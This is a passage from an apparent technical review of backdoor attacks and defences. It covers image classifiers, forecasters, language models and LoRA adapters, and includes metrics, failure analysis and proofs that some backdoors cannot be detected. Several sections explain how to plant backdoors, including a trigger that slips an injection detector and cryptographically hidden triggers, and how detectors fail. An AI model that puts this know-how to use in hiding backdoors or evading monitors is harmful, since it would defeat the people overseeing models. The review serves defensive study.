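Attack success rates in the table are highest against the two inference-time defences, and they rise steeply as the poisoning rate increases. Part of this rise probably comes from stronger attacks, because a model usually learns the trigger better from more poisoned examples. Abad and colleagues report success rates without a defence only as averages over all poisoning rates (about 74% across the five attacks and four networks on CIFAR-100), so it isn't possible to tell how much of the rise at each rate is due to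 the attack getting stronger rather than the defence getting weaker.

But against NAD, PDB and Trap and Replace, the same attacks' success rates fell or stayed roughly level. These three defences also have more access to the model, since PDB and Trap and Replace control the training run and NAD changes the weights.

The direction is odd for SCALE-UP in particular. The paper proves, for a simplified model, that triggered images keep their label when brightened if poisoned examples are nearly as common as clean ones. Heavier poisoning should therefore make triggered inputs easier to detect, if it has any effect.

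### What a success rate means when the defence rejects inputs

One possible explanation is how attack success is counted. In the first section's example, a detector stopped 900 of 1,000 triggered inputs, and 98 of the other 100 succeeded. The attacker's success rate is 9.8% of all 1,000 inputs but 98% of the 100 accepted, and 98% is also the rate with no detector.

Abad and colleagues define ASR as the number of backdoor activations divided by the number of triggered inputs fed to the model, but they don't say whether a rejected input counts as fed. Their statement that the backdoor remains active on the "non-filtered samples" under filters such as SCALE-UP doesn't settle this, because it would be true either way.

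Some of their figures are hard to explain unless they counted only the inputs that the defence accepted. On ImageNet-1K, SCALE-UP's average ASR was 33.4% for models trained on unpoisoned data, which have no backdoor. Several other defences scored 0.1% or less on the same models. SCALE-UP doesn't change the model's predictions, so it can't turn failed attacks into successful ones. Three runs would average 33.4% if two scored 0.1% and the third scored 100%, perhaps because only a few inputs passed the filter in that run and all of them happened to get the target label.

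BaDExpert's clean accuracy also suggests this. It was 78.7% on unpoisoned ImageNet-1K models, while the four undefended networks average about 69%. Rejecting inputs can't increase the number a model classifies correctly, but it can raise accuracy among those that remain. Missing runs could also explain the gap, because some configurations failed and the average could be higher if it left out networks weaker than the transformer, which alone scores 82.4%.

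The share of attacks that would get past SCALE-UP in use may therefore be much lower than its 84.3% figure. The rising figures for the two detectors are weak evidence of how quickly the detectors deteriorate.

SCALE-UP's clean accuracy on unpoisoned ImageNet-1K models was 20.2%. Whether or not that figure counts rejected images in the denominator, at most about a fifth of all clean images were both accepted by SCALE-UP and classified correctly by the model. The undefended networks classified more than two-thirds correctly, so SCALE-UP must have rejected most of the images they got right. It ranked images well on Tiny ImageNet in its own paper, so the problem may be a badly placed default threshold, as it was with TeCo.

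### From CIFAR-100 to ImageNet-1K

The next table compares the two datasets at a poisoning rate of 1%, except in the first row, which averages over all poisoning rates and so is only a rough baseline. The ImageNet-1K baseline leaves out AdvDoor and Narcissus, which succeeded less than 2% of the time there even with no defence. I-BAU is a repair method, and Meta-Sift selects a clean subset of the training data before training starts.

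| Defence | CIFAR-100: ASR | CIFAR-100: CA | ImageNet-1K: ASR | ImageNet-1K: CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 74.9% | 74.1% | 70.9% |
| SCALE-UP | 62.4% | 63.2% | 84.7% | 19.6% |
| BaDExpert | 73.9% | 82.1% | 57.3% | 76.8% |
| NAD | 33.2% | 64.5% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| I-BAU | 24.6% | 40.2% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Trap and Replace | 18.1% | 55.2% | 2.9% | 14.6% |
| Meta-Sift | 22.7% | 12.3% | 0.2% | 70.8% |
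| PDB | 36.7% | 64.8% | No result | No result |

I-BAU's ASR on ImageNet-1K is only 0.9%, but the model's accuracy is also only about 2%, so the attack fails because the model no longer works.

NAD's figures suggest that it broke down even more completely. With 1,000 classes, a model that gives every image the same label is right 0.1% of the time. Its ASR is 100% if that label is the attacker's target and 0% otherwise, so a mixture of such models could easily average 50%. Another defence, the training method ABL, had a clean accuracy of 0.1% to 0.2% in every poisoned ImageNet-1K setting. Its ASR was 0% at the two lowest poisoning rates, then rose to 33.3% and 100% at higher rates. We can learn almost nothing about backdoors from these ASRs, because models with such low clean accuracy barely classify images at all.

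A defender who chose a defence by its results on CIFAR-100 would have chosen badly for ImageNet-1K, and vice versa. Meta-Sift was close to useless on CIFAR-100, where it reduced clean accuracy to about 12%, but it was the only defence that worked well on the harder ImageNet-1K. PDB was among the best on CIFAR-100 and MNIST but didn't finish on ImageNet-1K within the time limit.

### A score for consistency across datasets

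Abad and colleagues summarise this variation with the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS). For one experiment, meaning one combination of attack, network and poisoning rate, take the ASR on each of the D datasets and compute their mean, μ. Then average the distances from that mean, and average again over all E experiments:

MADS = (1 / (E × D)) Σ_e Σ_i |ASR_{e,i} − μ_e|

If a defence leaves attack success rates of 5%, 50% and 95% on three datasets, the mean is 50% and the distances from it are 45, 0 and 45 points, so its MADS is 90/3 = 30. A second defence that leaves a rate of 95% on all three datasets gets a better score, 0, even though it fails on every one, because MADS measures only how much the rates vary between datasets.

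The score also depends on the attack. With no defence, Blended succeeds about 100% of the time on MNIST, 59% on CIFAR-100 and 88% on ImageNet-1K. On those averages, a defence that did nothing would score about 15. Subtracting the undefended success rate before comparing datasets would remove this effect.

Most defences varied a lot between datasets. Only Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB scored near zero for this variation, but none of the three generalises well. The first two badly damaged the ImageNet-1K models (see the table). PDB produced no ImageNet-1K results, so its score presumably rests on the two easier datasets. Abad and colleagues call the situation critical even for the defences that first looked promising.

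### Changing the network or the trigger

Comparisons between architectures also need a no-defence baseline for each one. On CIFAR-100 with no defence, Blended succeeds 99.5% of the time on the vision transformer but only 37% on VGG-19. A defence tested against Blended on VGG-19 could therefore have a reported attack success rate below 40% even if it had no effect.

Some of the differences between architectures are real, though. Without a defence, the average ASR is almost the same on DenseNet-121 (75%) and the transformer (77%), but Trap and Replace lowered it to about 7% on DenseNet-121 and only 51% on the transformer. Abad and colleagues take this as a sign that the method was tuned for convolutional networks. Among inference-time methods, the masking and patch-dropping defences described earlier have the reverse problem, working on transformers but failing on several convolutional networks.

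The trigger that looks hardest to a person isn't always hardest for a defence. On ImageNet-1K, BaDExpert left BadNets and Blended with high attack success rates (ASR), but not WaNet, whose warping is almost invisible. However, WaNet was also the weakest of the three without a defence, at about 54%. Compatibility clustering, which cleans the training data, left BadNets with an ASR of 93.8% on CIFAR-100, although a visible patch is the easiest trigger for most methods. Testing only against sophisticated attacks would have missed this failure. Against Narcissus on CIFAR-100, the methods that reduced ASR most also cut clean accuracy to single digits, while Trap and Replace reached a compromise of about 22% ASR and 53% accuracy.

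Small differences in these figures deserve little weight. Abad and colleagues repeated one setting ten times, using BadNets at a 0.5% poisoning rate on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100. The ASR varied widely for more than half of the defences, although clean accuracy was stable for most.

### Would tuning have rescued the defences?

Abad and colleagues compared the defences using default settings, which they consider the only fair and realistic option. They note that researchers had mostly found these settings by experiment, without giving a clear strategy for choosing them in an unfamiliar situation. They accept that using the defaults probably made several defences look worse than they are.

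The objection is partly right. A defender with clean images from the new dataset could have reset SCALE-UP's threshold to keep false alarms down, without knowing anything about the attack. This would have recovered much of the lost clean accuracy but missed more triggers. The ImageNet-1K result for SCALE-UP is therefore best read as showing how the published code performs when it is run unchanged, which is useful to know but isn't the best the method can do.

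An earlier comparison, *BackdoorBench*, supports the view that a defence's settings affect how well it works. It varied one important setting for each defence on CIFAR-10. Methods that prune neurons were especially sensitive to the changes, and some defences worked well only within a narrow range of values.

*BackdoorBench* is larger than Abad and colleagues' comparison, with 11,492 pairings of attacks and defences across 12 attacks, 16 defences, five poisoning rates, four networks and four datasets, though it doesn't cover every combination. The software includes six inference-time methods, among them STRIP, TeCo, SentiNet and SCALE-UP. But the paper analyses results only for methods that clean data, change training or repair models, so it gives no comparable evidence on how inference-time defences transfer.

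It does show that the loss on harder datasets isn't peculiar to one group's experiments. *BackdoorBench* scores each pairing by its defence effectiveness rate:

DER = (max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in CA) + 1) / 2

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. The formula penalises lost accuracy, so it scores broken models more sensibly than MADS does. I-BAU's ImageNet-1K figures in the table above are lower than the undefended averages by 0.732 for ASR and 0.688 for clean accuracy. Its score is therefore (0.732 − 0.688 + 1)/2 ≈ 0.52, barely better than no defence.

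Most defences had a much lower DER on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CIFAR-100. Most of them handled BadNets easily, but Blended, an attack from 2017, remained difficult on all four datasets.

Recovering the correct label also became harder as the number of classes grew, from CIFAR-10 (10 classes) through GTSRB (43) and CIFAR-100 (100) to Tiny ImageNet (200). This matters for purifiers, which have to return the correct label and not just avoid the attacker's. Ruling out the attacker's label leaves one option in a two-class model but 199 in a 200-class model. The *BackdoorBench* experiments didn't test purifiers, so applying the result to them is an inference.

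More poisoning also didn't always make attacks stronger in the benchmark. Without a defence, attack success usually rose with the poisoning rate, but under several fine-tuning defences it rose and then fell sharply. In one CIFAR-10 example, the model with 5% poisoning classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly before fine-tuning, so further training barely changed it. The model with 10% poisoning classified 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed it enough to disrupt the backdoor. Defences that filter the training set tended to get worse as poisoning increased, because more poisoned examples slipped through. That explanation doesn't apply to SCALE-UP, because its success depends on the share of triggered inputs it misses, not their number.

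### Moving from images to forecasts

Abad and colleagues tested only images, and so did *BackdoorBench*. *TimeGuard* is a much harder test of transfer because it applies image detectors to models that forecast numbers. For example, a traffic forecaster reads recent measurements from many road sensors and predicts the next few. An attacker who can alter some readings might plant a pattern that makes the model predict whatever traffic the attacker wants.

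The experiments used data on road traffic (PEMS03), weather (Weather) and electricity transformers (ETTm1). The Random attack inserts one fixed pattern, much like BadNets, while BackTime generates a different trigger for each input. Both attacks poisoned 3% of the time points and 30% of the variables. The table gives AUROC for three defences, averaged over three forecasting models. STRIP overlays other inputs on the one being tested, TeCo compares the effects of different corruptions, and IBD-PSC amplifies the model's parameters.

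| Dataset | Attack | STRIP | TeCo | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | Random | 0.518 | 0.563 | 0.364 |
| PEMS03 | BackTime | 0.501 | 0.478 | 0.486 |
| Weather | Random | 0.300 | 0.581 | 0.317 |
| Weather | BackTime | 0.497 | 0.547 | 0.390 |
| ETTm1 | Random | 0.490 | 0.614 | 0.378 |
| ETTm1 | BackTime | 0.477 | 0.524 | 0.486 |

The scores range from 0.36 to 0.56 on the traffic data and from 0.30 to 0.61 over all three datasets. TeCo did best, with an average of 0.551, compared with 0.943 on images. Liu and colleagues present it as needing no assumption about whether a trigger is universal, input-specific or invisible. IBD-PSC, which scored close to 1 on images, was below 0.5 in every row.

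Some of these scores are well below chance, and reversing STRIP's ranking on the Weather data would raise its AUROC against the Random attack from 0.30 to 0.70. But the defender would have to know that the ranking was backwards, and reversing it would not help against BackTime, where STRIP's score is almost exactly 0.5.

These results don't measure the original detectors directly, because a forecaster has no class labels. STRIP needs class probabilities to compute entropy, and the other two need a predicted class to follow. *TimeGuard* replaced criteria based on accuracy with ones based on forecasting error and designed new disturbances suited to time series. Other adaptations might work better. The detectors' designers would have had more reason to look for them, because *TimeGuard* argues for a training-time defence of its own.

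*TimeGuard* attributes much of the failure to dilution. If a trigger affects only 30% of the variables, a detector that gives the whole input one score mixes a few abnormal series with many normal ones. Results for the training defence fit this explanation. It normally decides which data to trust separately for each variable, and without this feature its effectiveness against the Random attack on PEMS03 fell from 0.868 to 0.478, on a scale similar to DER where 0.5 means no net benefit. A detector that scored each variable separately might recover some of the lost performance, but the experiments don't include one.

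The detectors were also slow. For 200 traffic inputs, the undefended models took about 2.5 seconds, IBD-PSC about 10, TeCo 38 and STRIP 278. *TimeGuard* calls this impractical for real-time forecasting. But STRIP took about 1.4 seconds per input, and a system that updates its forecasts every few minutes could probably tolerate that delay if the detector worked.

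## Why do the defences become tied to particular attacks?

One common explanation is overfitting. Abad and colleagues warn that testing on a few toy datasets, model families and attacks can lead to defences that are "overfitted to these particular scenarios". Strictly, a model overfits when it picks up accidental details of the data used to build it and so does worse on new data of the same kind, and the usual remedy is more data.

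Many of the failures described so far don't fit that definition, because a defence can be narrow by design without being fitted to any data. STRIP's threshold, for example, is set using only clean images. It misses triggers that work on only one class because it assumes that a trigger works on any image, and more BadNets examples wouldn't change that. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) had already observed in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* that every defence is aimed at one kind of attack and tends to perform well only if its threat model (its assumptions about what the attacker and defender know and control) holds.

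### What the gap consists of

A detector has a score s(x), where higher means more suspicious, and a threshold τ above which it flags the input. Let D be the distribution of clean inputs x, and let T_a be the operation that adds the trigger of attack a. If a missed trigger costs m and a false alarm costs c, the detector's expected loss is

L(a, D) = m × Pr[s(T_a(x)) ≤ τ] + c × Pr[s(x) > τ]

The designer chooses s and τ so that the average loss over K known attacks is low. On a new attack a′, perhaps with new clean data D′, the loss exceeds that average by

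G = L(a′, D′) − (1/K) Σ L(a_k, D)

Suppose m and c are both 1. If the detector misses 5% of known triggers and flags 5% of clean inputs, its loss is 0.10. If it misses 60% of the new triggers and still flags 5% of clean inputs, its loss is 0.65, so G is 0.55. G is also 0.55 if it misses 5% of the new triggers and flags 60% of clean inputs. These failures need different repairs, so a defender has to measure misses and false alarms separately. The same applies to purifiers, with wrong answers on triggered and clean inputs in place of misses and false alarms.

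At least four things can open the gap:

| Cause | Evidence that would identify it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong assumption about triggers | No threshold separates the new attack from clean inputs, although the attacker wasn't trying to evade the defence | A score based on a different property |
| Tuning on the attacks later used for testing | Results fall on new attacks that satisfy the defence's assumption, with the same clean data | Fewer adjustable settings, tuned on attacks kept out of the test |
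| A change in clean data | Scores on clean inputs move, even in a model with no backdoor | A new threshold, set on clean inputs from the new setting |
| An attacker's response | An attack evades the defence only when the attacker has trained against it | A property that the attacker can't remove without weakening the backdoor |

### A wrong assumption about triggers

A researcher can test for a wrong assumption by giving the detector the best possible threshold for the new data and checking whether its performance recovers. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a similar test on detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. These detectors also compare a score with a threshold, though they don't detect backdoors.

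With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless inputs in a dataset of direct attacks, the detectors missed 69% to 97% of one type of indirect attack, in which the hostile text is hidden in material the model reads. One detector, ProtectAI-v2, needed a different score, because resetting its threshold on harmless documents from the new setting didn't help. Those documents scored so high that a 1% false positive rate required a threshold at the very top of the scale, where the detector missed 98% and 99% of two types of indirect attack.

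### Tuning on the test attacks

Tuning a defence on the attacks used to test it is a form of overfitting. Suppose a designer tries 20 settings of a detector, each of which would catch 80% of triggered inputs on average over all possible attacks. On the few attacks in the experiment, each setting's result varies around that average by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the variations are independent and normally distributed, the best of the 20 will catch about 89% on average. The designer would then report a detection rate about 9 percentage points higher than users should expect against new attacks.

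Published results seldom show whether designers tuned a defence to particular attacks, because a table of final results leaves out the settings they tried and rejected. ZIP's Imagenette results are a partial exception, because ZIP used a weaker blur for BadNets than for the other attacks.

*HalluProbe* (2026), which presents a detector for models that take images and text, avoids this problem with its threshold. It sets the threshold at 0.023 using one model and one attack, BadNets, then keeps that value for every other model and attack. The results on other attacks therefore test whether the threshold transfers. Calibrating on the Color backdoor attack would have given a threshold of 0.018 or 0.019.

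Freezing the threshold doesn't rule out selection at an earlier stage, when researchers choose which ideas to develop. An idea that fails on BadNets is unlikely to become a paper. In this looser sense, a field can overfit to its standard attacks even if every team sets its thresholds honestly.

### A change in clean data

A change in clean data can ruin a detector when there is no attack at all. Suppose the scores of clean inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A 5% false positive rate puts the threshold at 1.645. The service then starts to receive a different kind of clean input, such as photographs taken at night, whose scores are one standard deviation higher on average. The false positive rate becomes

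Pr[Z > 1.645 − 1] = Pr[Z > 0.645] ≈ 26%

where Z is a standard normal variable. A service that handles 10,000 clean inputs a day would go from 500 false alarms to about 2,600.

A shift in the other direction is harder to notice. Suppose triggered inputs have a mean score of 3 and the same standard deviation as clean inputs, so the detector catches 91% of them. If the scores of clean and triggered inputs both fall by 1, the false positive rate drops to 0.4%, which looks like an improvement, but the detector catches only 64% of triggered inputs. AUROC stays at 0.98 because the ranking of the inputs hasn't changed.

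*SpecGuard* (2026) reports a shift of this kind in language models. Its score is the share of a draft model's tokens that the main model accepts, and this share falls when a trigger is present. On clean prompts, the average was about 0.83 for mathematical problems but 0.68 for news summaries, because a summary can reasonably continue in many ways. A threshold set on the mathematical problems could therefore flag many clean requests for summaries. The score still separated triggered prompts from clean ones fairly well on the summaries, with an AUROC of 0.874, so the threshold was the part that needed changing.

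Changes in clean data don't always push a detector's false alarm rate above its target. *IDEA* (2026) describes a detector for agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. Its designers altered 500 clean steps in six ways that were absent from the calibration data, including inverted colours, heavy compression and added noise, and the false alarm rate stayed at or below its target each time. They don't claim that this result is guaranteed beyond those six changes, because their guarantee requires the calibration and test data to be exchangeable, which roughly means that both come from the same source.

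Resetting a threshold can take very little data. In *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a few dozen clean examples from the new setting were enough to keep detection high, and using up to 100 didn't improve it. But with a small sample, the false positive rate can be well above what the defender expects. If a defender sets the threshold at the highest of 20 clean scores, the expected false positive rate is about 5%, but the true rate has a 12% chance of being above 10%. With 100 clean scores and the threshold at the fifth highest, that chance falls to about 2%.

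A change in the model can move the scores too. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested a detector that inspects LoRA adapters, small files of extra weights used to customise a language model. The detector judges whole adapters rather than inputs, but it also uses a score and a threshold. At each of three adapter sizes, the score separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly. But the threshold from the middle size caught no poisoned adapters at the smaller size and flagged every clean one at the larger size. The defender can read an adapter's size from its files, so this is easy to correct. A new threshold can't correct what happened when Lelle moved from a model with 1.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion, because the score itself became worse at separating poisoned adapters from clean ones, with its AUROC falling from 1.000 to 0.65.

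Sometimes it is better to change how a detector computes its score. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents another detector of backdoored models. Its designers had measured false positives only on models trained with one recipe. When they trained models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, the detector flagged two of six clean models. Rescaling the weight changes before computing the score removed both false positives, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that run.

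These results help explain SCALE-UP's low clean accuracy on unpoisoned ImageNet-1K models. Those models were not attacked, so an unfamiliar trigger or a clever attacker cannot have caused the low accuracy.

### An attacker's response

Triggered inputs score like clean ones both when the attacker has adapted to the defence and when the defence relies on a wrong assumption, so the scores alone aren't enough to tell which happened. Comparing versions of the same attack, with and without training against the defence, separates the two explanations. Liu and colleagues tested TeCo against a BadNets model trained to evade it, which allows this comparison. The trigger family and the clean data stayed the same, so the attacker's extra training caused the fall in AUROC.

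The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If an assumption is wrong for some existing triggers, a defender can add a second score that covers them, and the improvement should last as long as the triggers stay the same. But an attacker who knows about the second score can train against it too, as Qi and colleagues did with latent separability. Against such an attacker, the defender needs a property that is hard to remove without lowering clean accuracy. In TeCo's own tests, evasion greatly lowered clean accuracy for BadNets but hardly at all for ISSBA.

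### One backdoor can have several triggers

A defence can also fail when the model, the clean data and the backdoor stay the same, because a backdoor learned from one trigger may respond to other triggers that were never in the training data.

Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, measured how well a backdoor carries over to new triggers. Let ASR_A be the attack success rate with the trigger used in training, and ASR_F the average success rate over a family of triggers absent from training. The trigger generalisation gap is

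TGG = max(0, ASR_A − ASR_F)

A gap of zero means the new triggers, on average, work at least as well as the original. If the original works 98% of the time and the new ones average 95%, the gap is three percentage points.

The experiments covered all 75 combinations of five image datasets, five networks and three poisoning rates. In the default CIFAR-10 setting, the training trigger worked 99.5% of the time and the new family worked 97.1% of the time. The largest gap between the two in any combination was 5.4 points, and it never exceeded 3.5 points when 1% of the training data was poisoned.

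How well an unfamiliar pattern worked depended on whether the network represented it in much the same way as the original trigger. When Feng and colleagues chose variants at random from the same restricted set, without checking how the network represented them, the gap rose to 24.5 points. For variants from outside the set, the gap was 89.4 points, and success fell to about the level of random guessing. They also designed the attack to have a small gap, and most of the older attacks they tested lost more success when the trigger changed.

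IBD-PSC and SCALE-UP both detected Lilith with near-chance accuracy. Attacks generally succeeded more often against methods that purify the input than against methods that reshape the model's internal representation, although reshaping often lowered clean accuracy more. One would expect this difference in attack success if the new triggers look different but have a similar effect inside the network.

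Repaired models may have the same weakness. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested repaired models in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. On CIFAR-10, the repair method BAN cut the original trigger's success rate to between 8% and 21%, but other triggers, computed separately for each image, still succeeded 74% to 87% of the time. Such triggers often worked even after fine-tuning on correctly labelled images that carried the original trigger. Min and colleagues had found that this kind of repair resisted retraining, so a repair may be durable against the trigger it used and still leave the model vulnerable to others.

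These figures may overstate how much of the backdoor remains. An attacker who can compute a perturbation for each image can often make a model that never had a backdoor predict a chosen class. Abad, Franch and colleagues acknowledge that a high success rate alone doesn't prove that a perturbation uses the backdoor, so they steer their search along the direction in which the original trigger shifts the model's representation. This provides better evidence, but part of that direction may lead to the target class in any model. They also state that input filters fail against such triggers by design, but they tested only repair methods.

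Lelle found that a backdoor can spread to new triggers without any effort by the attacker. The attack targeted a language model that labels prompts as harmless or as attempted injections, and used a citation of one internet standard, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", as the trigger. Citations of other RFC documents also activated the backdoor, with an average success rate of 96%, but similar citations of non-RFC standards did so only 17% of the time. The same training gave another model, Llama 3.2 1B, a backdoor that responded mainly to the word "per". A defender who recovered the exact phrase and filtered it out would leave both backdoors usable, and couldn't tell from the phrase alone which other inputs to block.

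### Research habits that hide specialisation

Abad and colleagues' review of 183 defences helps explain why these problems often go unnoticed. The most common dataset is CIFAR-10, and the most common networks are ResNets. Most papers test between one and five attacks, usually including BadNets and Blended, both from 2017. The five most popular attacks all date from 2021 or earlier. Triggers are typically visible, and most attacks change the training labels.

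The review's introduction says that over 73% of defences are evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while its conclusion says that 73% are evaluated *only* on these. The introduction is more likely to be right, because the review also finds that most defences are tested on three datasets, which couldn't be true if 73% used only those two. ImageNet-1K appears in about 20% of the papers.

About 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). The introduction's claim that defences are "almost never" tested this way is therefore too strong. But the count doesn't measure how hard the simulated attackers tried, and a designer has little incentive to break their own defence.

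Testing a defence on more attacks doesn't help much if they share the property that the defence relies on. According to the review, WaNet is hard to see in the image but easy to find in the model's internal representation, while Adap-Blend is the reverse. Adding WaNet to a test that already includes BadNets is therefore a weak challenge to a detector that uses internal representations, even though the two triggers look completely different. Only nine of the 183 papers measure how stealthy their attacks are.

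Defences that work on the input are also rarely tested on more than one type of data, such as both images and text. The review's percentages imply that four of about 72 input-based defences were tested this way, compared with 14 of about 76 defences that work on a model's parameters. These counts are small, and some defences belong to more than one group. But most of the inference-time methods in this report work on the input, so their designers may have had few chances to find out that an assumption holds only for images.

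### When a specialised defence is the better choice

Specialisation is sometimes an advantage. Abad and colleagues note that overly general methods can be less effective, and that in many industrial settings a defence made for one application is more reliable. They recommend combining general and specialised defences.

There is a mathematical reason to specialise when the threat is known. Suppose the defender knows how likely each input x is among triggered inputs and among clean ones. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, states that at any given false positive rate, no test catches more triggered inputs than a threshold on the ratio

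Λ(x) = p(x | triggered) / p(x | clean)

The best detector therefore depends on the attack. *BaDExpert* uses this result to justify its score, which compares the confidence of a model that has kept only the backdoor with that of a model that represents normal behaviour. The justification holds only if both models are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches the true probabilities. Against WaNet on CIFAR-10, the method caught more than 97% of triggered inputs with a false positive rate below 1%.

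Covering more kinds of trigger also makes it harder to limit false positives. Take the detector from the earlier example, which catches 91% of one kind of trigger at a 5% false positive rate. To cover ten kinds with ten similar detectors and keep the total false positive rate within 5%, the defender could allow each detector 0.5%. Each threshold then rises from 1.645 to 2.576, and each detector catches only about 66% of its own kind of trigger. If the single detector catches only 5% of the other nine kinds, the same rate at which it flags clean inputs, it is the better choice when the defender is more than about 70% sure that its kind will appear.

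That calculation treats the attack as random. But an attacker who knows which detector is running can choose one of the other nine kinds of trigger. A specialised defence therefore makes most sense when something outside the attacker's control limits which triggers they can use. For example, an attacker who can only put stickers on road signs can't add a faint overlay to the whole camera image. Recovering the trigger from a past attack is a weaker reason to specialise, because the same backdoor may respond to other triggers.

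## Could any defence work against every backdoor?

An attacker can defeat a specialised defence by choosing a trigger it wasn't designed to handle, so a defender would prefer a defence that handles any trigger. Theoretical results show that no such defence is possible without assumptions about the data, the attacker or the task. Some defences have proofs that cover every attack within stated limits, but those limits rarely fit the image classifiers and language models discussed so far.

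### A trigger can be an ordinary feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* claims that detection without assumptions is ill-defined, and supports this with an experiment on ImageNet. The researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the training photographs of cats without changing the labels. The trained model was more likely to predict "cat" whenever they added a hat to a picture of something else.

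Now suppose that nobody tampered with the data, and that people who photograph cats simply like putting hats on them. The training set and the model could be exactly the same as in an attack. Any detector that uses only the data and the model, however good its algorithm, would then give the same result in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

Some triggers work without an attacker tampering with training. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer".

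This argument is about distinguishing an attack from a natural feature, which is a different problem from getting the right answer. For example, a person can see that a dog in a hat is a dog without knowing why the model associates hats with cats.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* proposes its own assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on examples with a certain feature when exactly k training examples have it. The feature's strength is the gain from one more example:

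s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If a natural feature were stronger than the planted trigger, it would make a better trigger, so there would be no reason to flag the planted one instead. Flagging the strongest feature is a sensible way to choose what to remove from a training set, but it may lead to removing natural features, and it doesn't directly help a defender who has only a finished model.

### Backdoored models that pass every practical test

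In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that hires a company to build a classifier for loan applications. The company wants a secret way to get any loan approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. Whether the bank can discover this backdoor depends on whether it can read the model's weights or only query the model.

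The company can use a digital signature to hide the backdoor from a bank that can only send queries. It keeps a secret key that produces signatures and builds into the model a public key that can only check them. The model checks whether part of each application is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the model approves the loan, and otherwise it behaves normally. If only one in 2¹²⁸ possible signatures is valid for a given application, a bank that tried a trillion a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

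This construction works for any model. The proof requires only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Each signature fits only one application, so someone who sees several doctored applications still can't produce a new one, and a list of known triggers would be useless as a filter.

But the proof only covers a bank that tests the model in advance. The construction is not designed to hide the public key from someone who reads the weights. A bank that finds the key there can run the signature check on every application that arrives and reject those that pass, even though it could not have found the backdoor by querying the model.

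The second construction hides the backdoor even from a bank that has all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, in which the first layer's weights are random and training changes only the final layer. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For one version, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that if certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. Some encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem being hard.

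This trigger is easier to copy than a signature, because the company adds the same secret pattern to every input. The result also doesn't extend to ResNets or transformers, where training normally adjusts every layer.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer and at a similar size, so that gradient descent (the standard training method) doesn't change it. A bank therefore couldn't rely on extra training to remove a backdoor it can't find.

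### Extending the proof to pre-trained networks

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, present an attack on pre-trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. It changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the network. If w is one of the columns of weights that the attack changes, the proof compares two versions of it:

- backdoored model: w + η + ξs
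- reference model: w + η

Here η is random noise added to every weight in the column, s is a secret direction that involves only a few of those weights, and ξ is a random number that sets the size of the change. The attacker computes a faint image pattern that pushes the network's activations along s, and the altered weights carry this signal to the target class.

Choudhary and colleagues prove that distinguishing the two models is at least as hard as Sparse PCA detection, the problem of deciding whether a set of random points varies slightly more in one unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates. Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can do this when the extra variation is small enough. They also prove that if the original model is usually confident enough, the noise alone hardly ever changes its answers, so the reference model is as harmless as the original.

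The proof compares the backdoored model with a harmless reference model that also contains added noise, not with models that honest developers publish. Choudhary and colleagues would count a detector that flags every model with signs of added noise as a failure, because it would also flag the reference model. But honest developers may seldom add such noise to a finished model, so the detector might raise few false alarms in a real repository.

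The theorem also describes what happens as layers become wider and doesn't give a figure for any particular network. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy averaged 86.8% for the reference models and 78.3% for the backdoored ones, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 4.3 points. If these accuracies are normally distributed, a rule that flags any model below 85% would catch about 94% of the backdoored models and flag almost none of the reference models. The defender would need to know what accuracy to expect, and the rule wouldn't work for the vision transformer, which lost only 0.2 points of accuracy. But the ResNet-18 result shows that the proof doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will stay hidden in networks of the sizes tested.

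The rest of the evidence is experimental. Three published detectors of backdoored models did little better than guessing on average over nine combinations of network and dataset. The share of backdoored models they flagged was on average 0.12 higher than the share of reference models they flagged, where a difference of 1 is perfect. Each combination had only ten models of each kind, and one detector reached a difference of 0.5 in two combinations. The attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 61% to 75% of the time on GTSRB.

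None of the three detectors checks incoming images for triggers. The attack adds the same pattern to every image, so a detector like STRIP, which looks for triggers that work on any image, might still catch it.

### A game in which the defender sees the trigger

A defender who acts at inference has one advantage over someone who inspects a model beforehand, because the trigger is there in the input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this situation as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

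1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function f from a known class of functions.
2. Chance picks an input x* from that distribution. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but can disagree on at most a share ε of all inputs.
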